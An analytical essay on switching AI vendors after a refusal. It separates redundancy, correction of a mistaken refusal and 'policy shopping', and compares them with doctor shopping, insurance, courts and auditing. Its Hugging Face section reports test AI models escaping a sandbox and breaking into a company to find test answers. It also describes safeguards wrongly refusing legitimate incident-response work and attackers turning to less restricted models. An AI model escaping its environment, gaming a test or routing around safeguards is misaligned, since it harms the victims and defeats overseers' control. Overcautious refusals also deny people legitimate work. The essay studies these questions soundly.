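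A model's general strength is also not enough to decide whether it is a suitable fallback, because a model can be stronger in one field and weaker in another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra achieved record scores on two virology tests but scored 61.6% on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. A company copying Anthropic's approach would have to compare models in the field of the refused task, much as Anthropic chooses its fallback model by category.

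C's safeguards are also unknown. Some safeguards cannot simply be moved from one model to another. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, and it trains them separately for each model because the patterns differ. B could not supply C with such a classifier. C may have good safeguards of its own, but Weidener and colleagues found that some models refuse almost nothing.

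The principle can still apply across vendors, but C itself has to meet it. If C has measured what its model can do and set its safeguards to match, its decision to examine the file is as well founded as the same decision by Anthropic's second model. If C has done neither, its willingness to answer is little evidence that answering is safe, even if its model is weaker than B's. B's refusal shows that the request was too risky for B's model under B's rules, or that B's classifier made a mistake, but it doesn't show what C's model can do or whether C's safeguards match.

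A product company could fill part of this gap before it writes its list. OpenAI publishes risk ratings for its models and currently rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High. The company could read such assessments, check that each vendor screens the kind of request in question, and allow a switch after a cybersecurity refusal only where both look adequate. This would take some judgement, since each vendor writes its own scale and one company's High may not match another's. The company would also have to do this outside the fallback lists described here, which record only the order of the models, not their capability or safeguards.

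## Redundancy, correction of a mistaken refusal and policy shopping

A fallback list doesn't record why a company added a second vendor. The first vendor's servers may sometimes fail, its safeguards may keep stopping permitted work, or its rules may forbid what the company wants to do.

Redundancy means keeping a second model ready so that the service keeps running during an outage or overload. In these cases the first vendor has made no decision about the task, so switching does not override anyone's judgement.

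Correcting a mistaken refusal means taking a refused task to another model because the first vendor's own policy allows the task. The policy must in fact allow it, and that must be the reason for the switch. Someone who switches without checking the policy isn't correcting a mistaken refusal, even if the policy happens to allow the task.

Policy shopping means choosing another vendor, after one has refused, because its rules or safeguards are looser. The new vendor doesn't have to officially permit the task, since two vendors can publish the same rules and enforce them very differently. The task doesn't have to be harmful, and some policy shopping is easy to defend, though the name sounds like an accusation. It recalls doctor shopping, where a patient visits one doctor after another for a prescription.

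Some switches fit none of these definitions. Developers may write a fallback list for outages that the gateway also applies to refusals. In that case nobody has checked the refusal or looked for a looser vendor, but the outcome can be the same as if someone had looked for one.

### Questions that separate the three

Five questions help distinguish redundancy, correction of a mistaken refusal and policy shopping. Here, the operator is whoever decided to switch agents, and a correct refusal is one that the vendor's policy supports, even if the policy is unwise.

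| Question | Redundancy | Correction | Policy shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the switch? | A technical failure | A refusal | A refusal |
| Why this second model? | It is reliable and available | It does this kind of work well | It is more lenient |
| Did anyone check the refusal against the first vendor's policy? | There was no refusal | Yes, and the policy allows the task | No, or the policy forbids the task |
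| Did anyone tell the second model about it? | There was nothing to tell | Ideally | Seldom |
| Would the operator still switch if the refusal were correct? | No, since refusals play no part | No | Yes |

The event that triggered the switch to another agent shows whether the switch was redundancy, as long as the software reports that event correctly. Cloudflare's gateway counts some refusals as errors, so a log of "errors" may contain both refusals and technical failures.

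It is harder to establish why the company chose the second model, because willingness to do a task is part of being competent at it. A malware analyst, for example, can't use a model that understands malware but refuses to read it. The company's tests of the candidate models are better evidence of its reason. It was looking for competence if it gave them work it was entitled to do and compared the quality of the results, and for leniency if it gave them tasks that the first vendor forbids and kept whichever model complied.

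An operator can check a refusal by comparing the request with the first vendor's policy. Being sure of one's own good intentions is not enough, because a vendor can forbid or restrict an innocent task. An automatic fallback leaves no time for this check, but a company can do it in advance for a whole class of tasks. For instance, it might decide that B's policy allows the analysis of files found on the company's own servers, and send only those tasks to C after B refuses them on cybersecurity grounds.

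An operator's failure to tell C about B's refusal is weak evidence of policy shopping, since gateways normally resend the same request with nothing added. An honest operator may also leave out the refusal for fear that C will just copy B's answer. Rewording the request to hide whatever led B to refuse is much stronger evidence.

The last question is the most decisive and the hardest for an outsider to answer. Suppose B reviews the case and confirms that its policy does forbid the task. An operator who was correcting a mistake then has no reason to switch vendors, but a policy shopper switches anyway. People can have both motives and may not know which is stronger until a vendor confirms that its policy forbids the task.

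### One line of configuration, three purposes

None of this is visible in the software. Here is a simplified fallback list with invented names:

`models: ["vendor-b/agent", "vendor-c/agent"]`

One company writes this line because B was down twice last month. Another writes it because B's classifier keeps blocking malware analysis that B's policy allows. A third sells a service that B's policy bans, and puts B first only because B is cheaper for the requests it accepts. The three lines are identical, so a gateway that treats refusals as a trigger for switching vendors behaves the same way for all three companies.

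The same line can also serve all three purposes at one company in one morning. At nine, B is overloaded and C takes over. At ten, B mistakenly blocks the engineer's suspicious file, and C analyses it. At eleven, an employee asks for a program to steal a colleague's passwords, B rightly refuses, and the request goes to C like the others. The developers may have written the list with entirely good intentions, and those intentions haven't changed since.

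A separate list for refusals, such as LiteLLM offers, shows that someone thought about refusals but not what they concluded. To learn that, an auditor would need records from outside the code, such as the request to approve the change, the tests the company ran before choosing C, or a note of which tasks may be passed on and why. A company that wants to be able to prove its good faith later should write that note when it writes the list.

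### Hugging Face in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a well-documented switch after a refusal, and the definitions don't settle it as easily as one might expect.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. Staff wanted AI agents to go through the log of the attacker's actions, rebuild the timeline, extract traces that would identify the intruder elsewhere, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reported that AI did this in hours instead of the usual days. But a model has to read the attacker's material to do this work, so the requests contained live attack commands, code that exploits software flaws, and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its programs. The commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests.

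Hugging Face named the models only in its fuller report of 27 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, goes slightly further and suggests a complete failure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

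The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face favoured a model on its own machines because such a model could not lock the responders out. It named privacy as a second benefit, since neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Privacy can't have prompted the switch, because the staff had begun by sending the logs to outside vendors, but it is still a good reason to prefer a local model to a second vendor once the first has refused.

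Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave another reason in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He said a company under attack can't risk a vendor flagging its account. This worry is sensible, since a customer can lose all access to a model after repeated blocks.

Hugging Face had thought the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced cybersecurity refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its public products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

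The developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's models to defend itself against OpenAI's models. He was guessing which vendors had refused, and the later report named Anthropic's models instead. His broader complaint still holds, because the attacking models ran with fewer restrictions than the models available to the investigators.

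The switch was not redundancy, because a refusal triggered it. The second model had to be competent as well as willing. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a study of the incident for security chiefs, wrote for the training institute SANS that the log was full of the agent's monologues and of test code that looked like malicious software. A willing model that couldn't tell these from real evidence would have misled the investigators. On the third question, the staff knew that their work was legitimate, but the first disclosure describes no check against the vendor's usage policy. The fourth question hardly applies, because there was no second vendor to tell.

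The answer to the fifth question depends on what makes a refusal correct. One possible reason is that the vendor forbids this work even to genuine investigators. Hugging Face would very probably have switched anyway in that case, since Delangue told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". On this reading, the switch has an element of policy shopping. A refusal can also be correct because the task itself is harmful, but nothing suggests that Hugging Face would have used GLM-5.2 to attack somebody.

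On balance, this looks like the correction of a mistaken refusal. The company raised the blocks with the vendors, which a policy shopper would have little reason to do, and Anthropic's warning about its cybersecurity classifier makes a mistake plausible. The check is missing, though, and it is easy to skip when an intruder has just been inside the company's systems.

An attacker can follow almost the same path. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) describes an attacker who first tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, could use them only for minor tasks, and ran the attacks with an open-weight model. Someone who saw only the order in which the models were used could not tell this attacker from Hugging Face's investigators.

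Despite Hugging Face's disclaimer, others used its experience to argue against safeguards on hosted models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Delangue went further than his company's disclosure. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes him as saying that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions", which also suits his company, whose business depends on open models. The analyst Shrenik Kothari told AsiaOne that vendors should change who gets access instead of removing the safeguards. The incident supports Kothari's conclusion better than Sacks', because the safeguard stopped the wrong people, and a vendor can fix that by learning who is asking.

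### Harder cases

OpenCode, a coding agent that works with many vendors' models, confirmed a break-in in October 2026. *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* (Claessens, 2026) reported that it affected 1.4% of users of OpenCode's Console service. The intruder may have taken API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the vendors use to identify paying customers. Several people reported suspicious charges.

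An incident like this could give the defenders every kind of reason to change vendor. If they cancel the exposed keys and can't reach OpenAI until new ones are in place, using another vendor in the meantime is redundancy, even though OpenAI's service is working. If the thief used a key for hacking and OpenAI suspended the whole account, that policy decision would also stop the customer's ordinary programming. The policy doesn't forbid ordinary programming, so moving that work elsewhere is a correction. If the defenders send the intruder's tools to an agent for analysis and it refuses, they are in Hugging Face's position.

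They might also want an agent to break into the thief's server and delete the stolen keys. Vendors' policies generally forbid breaking into a system without its owner's permission, and OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse do so explicitly. Looking for an agent that will do it is policy shopping, even though the people looking are the victims, because the definitions apply to the task and not to who requests it.

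Suppose B's policy allows violence in fiction but forbids usable instructions for making a poison, and B refuses to write a novelist's scene in which a pharmacist poisons her brother. If the scene needs only her nerves, the smell of the kitchen and an unnamed powder, B has made a mistake, and asking C is a correction. If the novelist insists on a recipe that would work, B is right under its own policy. Going to C for the recipe is then policy shopping, even if the novelist is sincere, because a reader could follow the recipe too. The novelist can find out which case applies by asking B again for the scene without the recipe. If that version is good enough, the novelist doesn't need C.

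Suppose the developers of a companion app, which offers conversations with an artificial character, want sexually explicit content for adults. Vendor B forbids this and vendor C allows it. If the developers read both policies and send these conversations to C from the start, they are choosing a supplier whose terms fit the product. This isn't policy shopping, because no vendor has refused anything. If they send the conversations to B first and then to C when B refuses, they are policy shopping by definition, though what they want may be lawful and harmless.

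The second design is worse in practice because it doesn't pass on B's reason for refusing. B might refuse because its rules prohibit explicit content or because the user appears to be fourteen, and a plain fallback list sends the conversation to C in both cases. Developers who choose C openly can check ages first and use C only for adults. They also avoid sending B conversations that B's rules prohibit.

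State censorship is the clearest example of defensible policy shopping. Suppose a student asks a Chinese vendor's model how people organised a protest in China, and it refuses because the law obliges the vendor to restrict such content. The student then asks a foreign vendor because its rules are looser. This is not the correction of a mistaken refusal, since the first refusal was correct under the vendor's own policy. Most people outside the censoring government would see nothing wrong with what the student did, because the rule protects the state from what its citizens might learn without protecting anyone from harm.

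A censor could describe the student in the same words that B would use about someone seeking a poison recipe. Calling both of them policy shoppers is accurate, but it leaves open whether the rule each avoided deserved respect. That depends on whom the rule protects and what the answer would let someone do.

### Going back to the vendor that refused

A customer whose work is legitimate can also return to B and prove it. Trusted access schemes exist for this purpose, and OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Since both could word the request the same way, OpenAI checks the person making it.

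When a gateway passes the suspicious file to C, C receives the same ambiguous request that B did. If the engineer's company instead proves its identity to B, B has information it lacked when it refused, so both its refusal and its later answer can be reasonable. A claim of authority inside the prompt is a poor substitute for this proof because anyone can type one, and Campbell and colleagues found that such claims made refusals more frequent.

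OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. Its two levels, Blue and Red, date from August 2026. The table follows the current rules of OpenAI.

| Access | Intended work | Models with fewer refusals | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Code review, patching and general defence | None | Any customer |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response and the sorting of reported flaws | Several, including GPT-6 Sol, but not Astra | Approved individuals and organisations |
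| Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits for them | More models, including Astra, plus special cybersecurity models | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |

Blue covers both the suspicious file and the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, but it won't remove most refusals of advanced security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on advanced security tasks. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special model for Red customers, completed 95%. The test doesn't measure how well Blue handles malware analysis, because it consists of the harder tasks that OpenAI reserves for Red.

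The scheme also makes it harder to call a refusal mistaken. OpenAI's policy allows authorised malware analysis, but lists it under Blue rather than standard access. OpenAI may therefore intend to refuse an unverified engineer whose task is legitimate, because it hasn't yet established who is asking. If the engineer then goes to C, they avoid a check they could probably pass, so this is a weaker case of correction than switching after B's classifier has misread a file.

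An individual applicant for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security work and how it plans to use the models. It reviews each request, and neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved customer still has to turn them on.

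Approved customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell it, build it into a product or pass outside users' requests through it. The company in the suspicious-file example could use it, because the engineer is an employee and the company owns the server. A software business with a thousand outside customers could not use its approval to run their refused requests through Daybreak. It would have to send those requests to OpenAI under standard safeguards, or look into OpenAI's separate programme for partners.

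Delays and failures are a more serious drawback. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told a rejected applicant that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not explain the result. Other applicants, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, said they had failed even after completing the identity check. In August some approved users wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their Blue access had vanished, one a day after receiving it. OpenAI has apologised for its own error that disrupted access, and asked the users it contacted to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. Forum complaints can't show how common such problems are, but a single failure at the wrong moment could leave a security team without the model it was counting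 on.

Hugging Face's experience shows that trusted access can come too late. OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into trusted access on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The investigators had already turned to GLM-5.2 by then. OpenAI was also not the vendor that had refused, since the later report named Anthropic's models. Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have addressed the refusals more directly, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack.

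Lee wrote in the SANS article, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He noted that he was promoting a study he had helped to write. He is right about emergencies, but a company can prepare in both ways. If the company gets approval before an emergency, it can do most of its legitimate work with B instead of switching, and B still screens the requests. The company then needs the tested second model for whatever B continues to block, and for material that shouldn't leave its machines. Daybreak doesn't help with that material, because approval doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining the data.

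If the work can wait, it is usually better to go back to B first. B may correct the mistake for other customers as well, and the engineer doesn't have to guess whether C's safeguards are adequate. However, the engineer may have to use a less capable model. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verified defender may have to use an older OpenAI model if Astra refuses to read the file.

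## How medicine, insurance, courts and auditing treat a second request

A patient who can't get opioids from one doctor can ask another, and a company that expects a bad audit report can hire a new auditor. Life insurers and judges also receive requests that someone else has already turned down. People in all these fields have had to decide whether the second decision-maker should know about the first request and whether the first refusal should be final. Outside the courts, a refusal almost never binds the next decision-maker.

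### Doctor shopping and prescription monitoring

US doctors may never learn that a colleague has refused a patient, but they can look up what other doctors have prescribed. *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping Among the Family Members of Patients*, which used data from 2016, counts 49 states with a prescription drug monitoring programme. Each programme is a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* explains that prescribers, pharmacists and law enforcement can search it for a named patient.

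The database therefore records prescriptions but not refusals. If three doctors refuse a patient and a fourth prescribes, a fifth doctor who checks the database will see only the fourth doctor's prescription and is still free to prescribe.

Before these databases were common, doctors often could not find out about one another's prescriptions. *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers” in the United States* (McDonald and Carlson, 2013) analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 2008 and identified an extreme group, 0.7% of buyers, who obtained an average of 32 prescriptions from 10 different prescribers.

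Patients who use many prescribers are more likely to overdose. *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping* cites a study in which patients with four or more prescribers in a year had 6.5 times the odds of a fatal opioid overdose compared with patients who had fewer. Patients with four or more pharmacies had 6.0 times the odds. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids* found that doctor shoppers in Quebec were about five times as likely to overdose, though this estimate has a wide margin of error because the sample contained few overdoses.

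These comparisons can't show how many deaths a second refusal would have prevented, because addiction or severe pain could lead someone both to see more doctors and to overdose. The Quebec researchers add that most opioid overdoses involved no doctor shopping and that illicit fentanyl was the main cause of the crisis.

A count of prescribers doesn't show why a patient saw them. According to *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020*, researchers usually identify doctor shopping by the number of prescribers and pharmacies over 90 days to two years, and their estimates of its prevalence range from 1% to 7.5%. But a patient may also visit several doctors because the first prescribed too little. *An inevitable wave of prescription drug monitoring programs* calls such patients "pseudo-addicts" and warns that their history may deter a doctor from prescribing what they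 need.

A risk score can make this kind of error harder to challenge. The commercial product NarxCare turns the database entries into a score for each patient, but *Automated opioid risk scores* notes that its maker doesn't disclose the data sources behind the score. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* describes a 2021 *WIRED* report about women with conditions such as endometriosis who reportedly couldn't get pain medicine because of high scores. The following year, the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine and 21 colleagues wrote to the state's Department of Justice about the algorithm's secrecy and the lack of independent research. The patients' accounts are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens.

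Refused patients may also turn to something more dangerous. *Denial of prescription pain medication among people who use drugs in Vancouver* followed 1,168 people who had asked for a pain prescription. They reported a denial in 21.7% of the six-month periods studied, and a denial was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a non-fatal overdose. This doesn't prove that the denials caused overdoses, because doctors may refuse the patients who are already at greatest risk.

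The benefit of the databases is also uncertain. They may reduce opioid prescribing overall, but *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop* found insufficient evidence in 2020 that they reduced doctor shopping or overdoses. They also track each patient separately, so they can miss doctor shopping done through relatives. Of nearly 1.5 million opioid prescriptions that privately insured American families filled in 2016, 0.6% were filled while another family member met the criteria for doctor shopping.

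### The life insurers' shared file

At a Society of Actuaries meeting in 1998, a speaker asked what would stop an applicant whom one life insurer had rejected from walking down the street to the next and being less honest. The speaker was explaining MIB, an organisation that about 360 life and health insurers in the United States, Canada and the Caribbean use to exchange information about applicants. MIB's *Consumer Privacy Policy* and its other public documents describe the following procedure:

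1. The insurer gives the applicant a notice about MIB and obtains signed permission to search the database and report to it.
2. It compares the application with any file that MIB holds on that person.
3. If the two conflict, the insurer has to investigate. MIB forbids members to turn someone down or charge them more on the strength of the file alone.
4. If the insurer finds a significant fact of its own, such as a medical condition, a dangerous hobby or a bad driving record, it sends MIB a confidential code for it. It does this whether or not the applicant ends up buying a policy.

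MIB says it has no record of whether an insurer accepted or declined an application, or how the insurer rated the applicant. This makes sense because insurers set their own standards. One may decline an applicant whom another would accept at a higher price, so the second insurer learns more from the medical fact than from the first insurer's decision.

MIB does generate its own code when someone has applied for insurance unusually often in the previous seven years. An insurer can't tell from the code whether six insurers rejected the applicant or the applicant was just comparing six prices, which is another reason to require an investigation.

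The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets applicants get a free copy of their file every year and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, and it requires the insurer that reported the information to look at it again. MIB says only 1–2% of files need changes, though that figure may leave out errors that applicants never noticed. Codes disappear from the file after seven years. An applicant with a wrong code is in a better position than a patient with a wrong NarxCare score, because the applicant has agreed to the search, can read the file and knows where to complain.

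### Courts that move a case and courts that end it

Forum shopping is when a litigant chooses, from the courts that could hear a case, the one most likely to rule in their favour. It usually happens before any court has ruled, so it resembles comparing several vendors' policies before sending the first request. US federal judges can limit it by transferring a case to another district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses, which changes the judge without deciding the claim.

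A final judgment has a much stronger effect. Under the doctrine of res judicata (Latin for "a matter judged"), the same parties cannot bring the same claim again. Thomson Reuters' *What is res judicata* stresses that this bar applies in any court, not just the one that gave the judgment. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Refuses to Revamp Preclusion Law in Lucky v. Marcel* describes the doctrine's two traditional forms. Claim preclusion bars the whole claim, including arguments that a party could have made the first time but didn't. Issue preclusion stops the parties from reopening a question that the first court actually decided and needed to decide to reach its judgment.

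An earlier judgment bars a second suit only if it was "on the merits", meaning that it decided who was right. If a court dismisses a case because it has no power to hear it, the claimant can take the case to a court that does. Some AI refusals, such as Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals, are closer to that kind of dismissal, because they give another vendor little reason to refuse the same work.

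Wiretap applications resemble AI requests more closely than ordinary lawsuits do, because the judge hears only from the applicant. US law has a strict rule on second applications for intelligence work and a milder one for criminal investigations.

U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets a strict rule for the special court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. If one of its 11 judges denies an application, no other judge may hear the same application alone, although the full court may. The same law also requires the judge who denies it to write down every reason immediately, and it lets the government ask a three-judge court, and then the Supreme Court, to review the denial.

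If one judge denies a wiretap request in a criminal investigation, another may consider it afresh. The U.S. Code requires the applicant to describe every earlier application they know of that involved the same people, places or equipment, and what the judge decided. *Reports concerning intercepted wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a section of the Code, also requires judges to report their denials each January to the office that administers the federal courts.

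The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America, Appellant v. Joseph A. Bellosi* (1974) shows how seriously a court can take that duty. In 1972, officials investigating illegal gambling asked a judge for permission to tap a telephone and named Warren Cooper as a target. They deliberately did not tell the judge that the government had applied to another judge the year before to intercept Cooper's calls in a narcotics case. The government argued that the disclosure rule existed only to stop officials from going from judge to judge, and that the narcotics case was a separate matter.

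The court disagreed and upheld the exclusion of the wiretap evidence. It reasoned that another judge's decision could be useful even in a separate investigation, for instance by suggesting conditions such as limited hours. The first judge had granted the earlier application, so the officials weren't hiding a refusal. Applicants must disclose the whole history because they can't be trusted to decide which parts matter.

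### Opinion shopping among auditors

An auditor gives investors an independent opinion on a company's accounts. The auditor may warn that the company might not survive the near future (a going-concern opinion) or report that its internal financial controls are inadequate. Managers who expect such bad news may look for a more agreeable auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping.

Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a company listed in the US must publicly report a change of auditor within four business days. It must state whether the old auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements over the last two financial years, including resolved ones. The old auditor provides a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and the company must disclose any refusal to provide one. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*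 reminds companies to repeat the information for at least two years in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings.

*AS 2610*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed US companies, also requires a new auditor to question the old one before its acceptance of the job is final. The questions cover disagreements, fraud, management's honesty and the reasons for the change. The client has to give permission because the old auditor owes it confidentiality. If the client refuses, the new auditor must ask why and weigh the refusal when deciding whether to take the job.

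The new auditor then has to gather its own evidence and reach its own conclusion, and it may not cite the old auditor's work as a basis for its opinion. It can therefore use the old auditor's warnings without just copying that auditor's conclusion. The danger in telling vendor C about vendor B's refusal is that C will just copy it.

### Whether a new auditor gives a better opinion

Early American studies concluded that opinion shopping was futile, since new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the company would have received if it had stayed. A company in serious trouble may improve its chances of avoiding a warning by switching, even if the new auditor ends up issuing one.

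Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied the same method to opinions on internal controls. They estimated P0, the probability of a bad opinion if the company kept its auditor, and P1, the probability if it dismissed the auditor. They counted a company as opinion shopping in either of these cases:

- P1 < P0, and the company dismissed its auditor.
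- P1 > P0, and the company kept its auditor.

In an invented example, a company has a 40% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 25% chance from a new one. Switching would be opinion shopping, and so would staying if the figures were reversed.

Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States from 1996 to 1998. Audit committees, which are supposed to oversee the choice of auditor, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. When they disapproved, their independent members were more likely to leave, either in protest or because managers removed them.

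Later studies disagree about which opinions companies can shop for. Newton and colleagues found that companies successfully shopped for better internal-control opinions between 2005 and 2011, mainly where auditors competed hard for clients, but found no such effect for going-concern warnings. Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, found that financially distressed companies avoided going-concern warnings by opinion shopping. *Do Publicly Traded Companies Engage in Opinion Shopping* reached a similar result for companies that had already received a going-concern warning.

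According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Chung and colleagues classified about 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers, and 16% of those received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the others. Their method counts a company as a shopper even if it keeps a lenient auditor out of habit, so the 57% figure doesn't mean that most managers set out to avoid a warning.

Later outcomes are better evidence. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the rest. Chung and colleagues found that missed warnings and later corrections to the accounts were more common among shoppers that had switched auditors, but not among shoppers that had stayed. Switching therefore seems to get some companies a better opinion than they deserve, even though they have to disclose the switch. CFO reports that opinion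 shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, after Congress created the PCAOB, and then returned to its earlier level.

### The legitimate second opinion

A patient who is unsure about a diagnosis may also go from one doctor to another, and few people would object. The patient usually brings the first doctor's findings, explains what that doctor advised and is prepared to hear the same advice again. The second doctor knows about the first opinion but isn't bound by it. Hiding the first opinion would defeat the purpose, since the patient wants to know which doctor is right. A doctor shopper wants a prescription and so has a reason to hide the earlier visits.

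Some auditor changes appear to work like second opinions. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied US companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another office of the same firm. These companies succeeded in avoiding going-concern warnings, but those with a low risk of bankruptcy succeeded more often. The low-risk companies tended to choose offices that rarely issued false warnings, and the quality of their reported earnings was higher afterwards. Chen and colleagues concluded that the moves mostly corrected poor information and improved the audits.

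A more favourable second answer does not prove opinion shopping, because the first answer may have been wrong. A client that changes offices also stays within one firm, which has its own reputation to protect. In that respect, the move is more like Anthropic's fallback between Claude models than a switch from vendor B to vendor C.

| Request | Who records what | Who can see it | Effect on the second decision |
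|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid prescription | Pharmacies record what they dispense, but not refusals | Prescribers, pharmacists and law enforcement | Informs it |
| Life insurance | Insurers record risks, but not decisions | Member insurers with permission, and the applicant | Informs it, but cannot justify a refusal alone |
| Civil claim | The court records its judgment | Usually anyone | Binds it, once the judgment is final |
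| Foreign-intelligence surveillance | The judge writes down the reasons for a denial | The reviewing courts, under seal | Binds other single judges |
| Criminal wiretap | The applicant lists earlier applications and their outcomes | The next judge | Informs it |
| Company audit | The company reports the change and past disagreements | Anyone, and the new auditor can learn more | Informs it |
| Second medical opinion | The first doctor keeps notes | The second doctor, if the patient shares them | Informs it |

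### What AI vendors lack

Medicine, insurance, courts and auditing rely, to varying degrees, on a known identity, a common record, a right of appeal and a regulator. AI vendors have only parts of these.

AI vendors have made the most progress on identity. A vendor knows which account is paying and, under schemes such as Daybreak, may know who the user is. But OpenAI's approval of a user doesn't verify that user to Anthropic, and a vendor behind a gateway may see the product company's account without knowing which engineer sent the request. The prescription databases also show that checking one person's identity doesn't stop a relative from making the request instead.

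AI vendors have no shared record like MIB's, because they return their refusals to the customer, who need not tell anyone else. Auditing rules work without a central file because the new auditor has to ask the old one, and the client has to explain any refusal to allow this. Vendor C has no equivalent duty to ask whether B has already refused.

The appeals that AI vendors offer are inconsistent, as the complaints about OpenAI's trusted access showed, and vendors explain individual refusals only briefly, if at all. By contrast, a judge who refuses a surveillance request has to give full reasons, and a higher court can overrule the decision.

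No US regulator tells AI vendors how to treat a request that another vendor has refused. China regulates a different matter, the political content that vendors must refuse. Without a regulator, a customer has nobody outside the vendor to complain to, and a vendor that asks about earlier refusals may lose business to one that doesn't.

US auditors work under common auditing standards and federal judges apply the same statutes, but each AI vendor writes its own usage policy, so the courts are a poor model for binding one vendor to another's refusal. Life insurers also lack a shared standard, and they deal with this by exchanging facts instead of decisions. In the case of the suspicious file, C would learn that B had found text planted to manipulate an AI analyst, not just that B had refused. C could then check the file itself, and the engineer could correct B's finding if it was wrong.

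## Whether a refusal is evidence against the task

When vendor B refuses the suspicious file, the orchestrator may receive only the decision, not the facts behind it, and has to judge how much more cautious to be. A refusal is like a positive medical test, whose value as evidence depends on how common the condition is and how often the test is wrong.

### A refusal as a test result

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of requests of a certain kind are harmful, meaning that an answer would help someone do serious damage. Vendor B's model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the model refuses 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so about 27% of its 670 refusals are of harmful requests.

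Suppose the orchestrator sends all 670 refused requests to vendor C. If C's model has the same error rates as B's and its errors are independent of B's, it accepts 10% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones. If the company picked C for leniency, C might accept 80% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones.

| Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
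| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| B refuses | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| B refuses and an equally careful C agrees | 18 | 466 | 4% |
| B refuses and a lenient C agrees | 144 | 485 | 23% |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds of harm after a reply = odds before × (share of harmful requests that get this reply ÷ share of harmless requests that get it)

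B's refusal multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. The careful model's agreement multiplies them by 10/95, which undoes most of the increase. The lenient model's agreement multiplies them by 80/99, which hardly changes them, but its refusal would multiply them by 20/1, slightly more than B's refusal does. A company that uses a lenient model therefore learns much more from a refusal than from an agreement.

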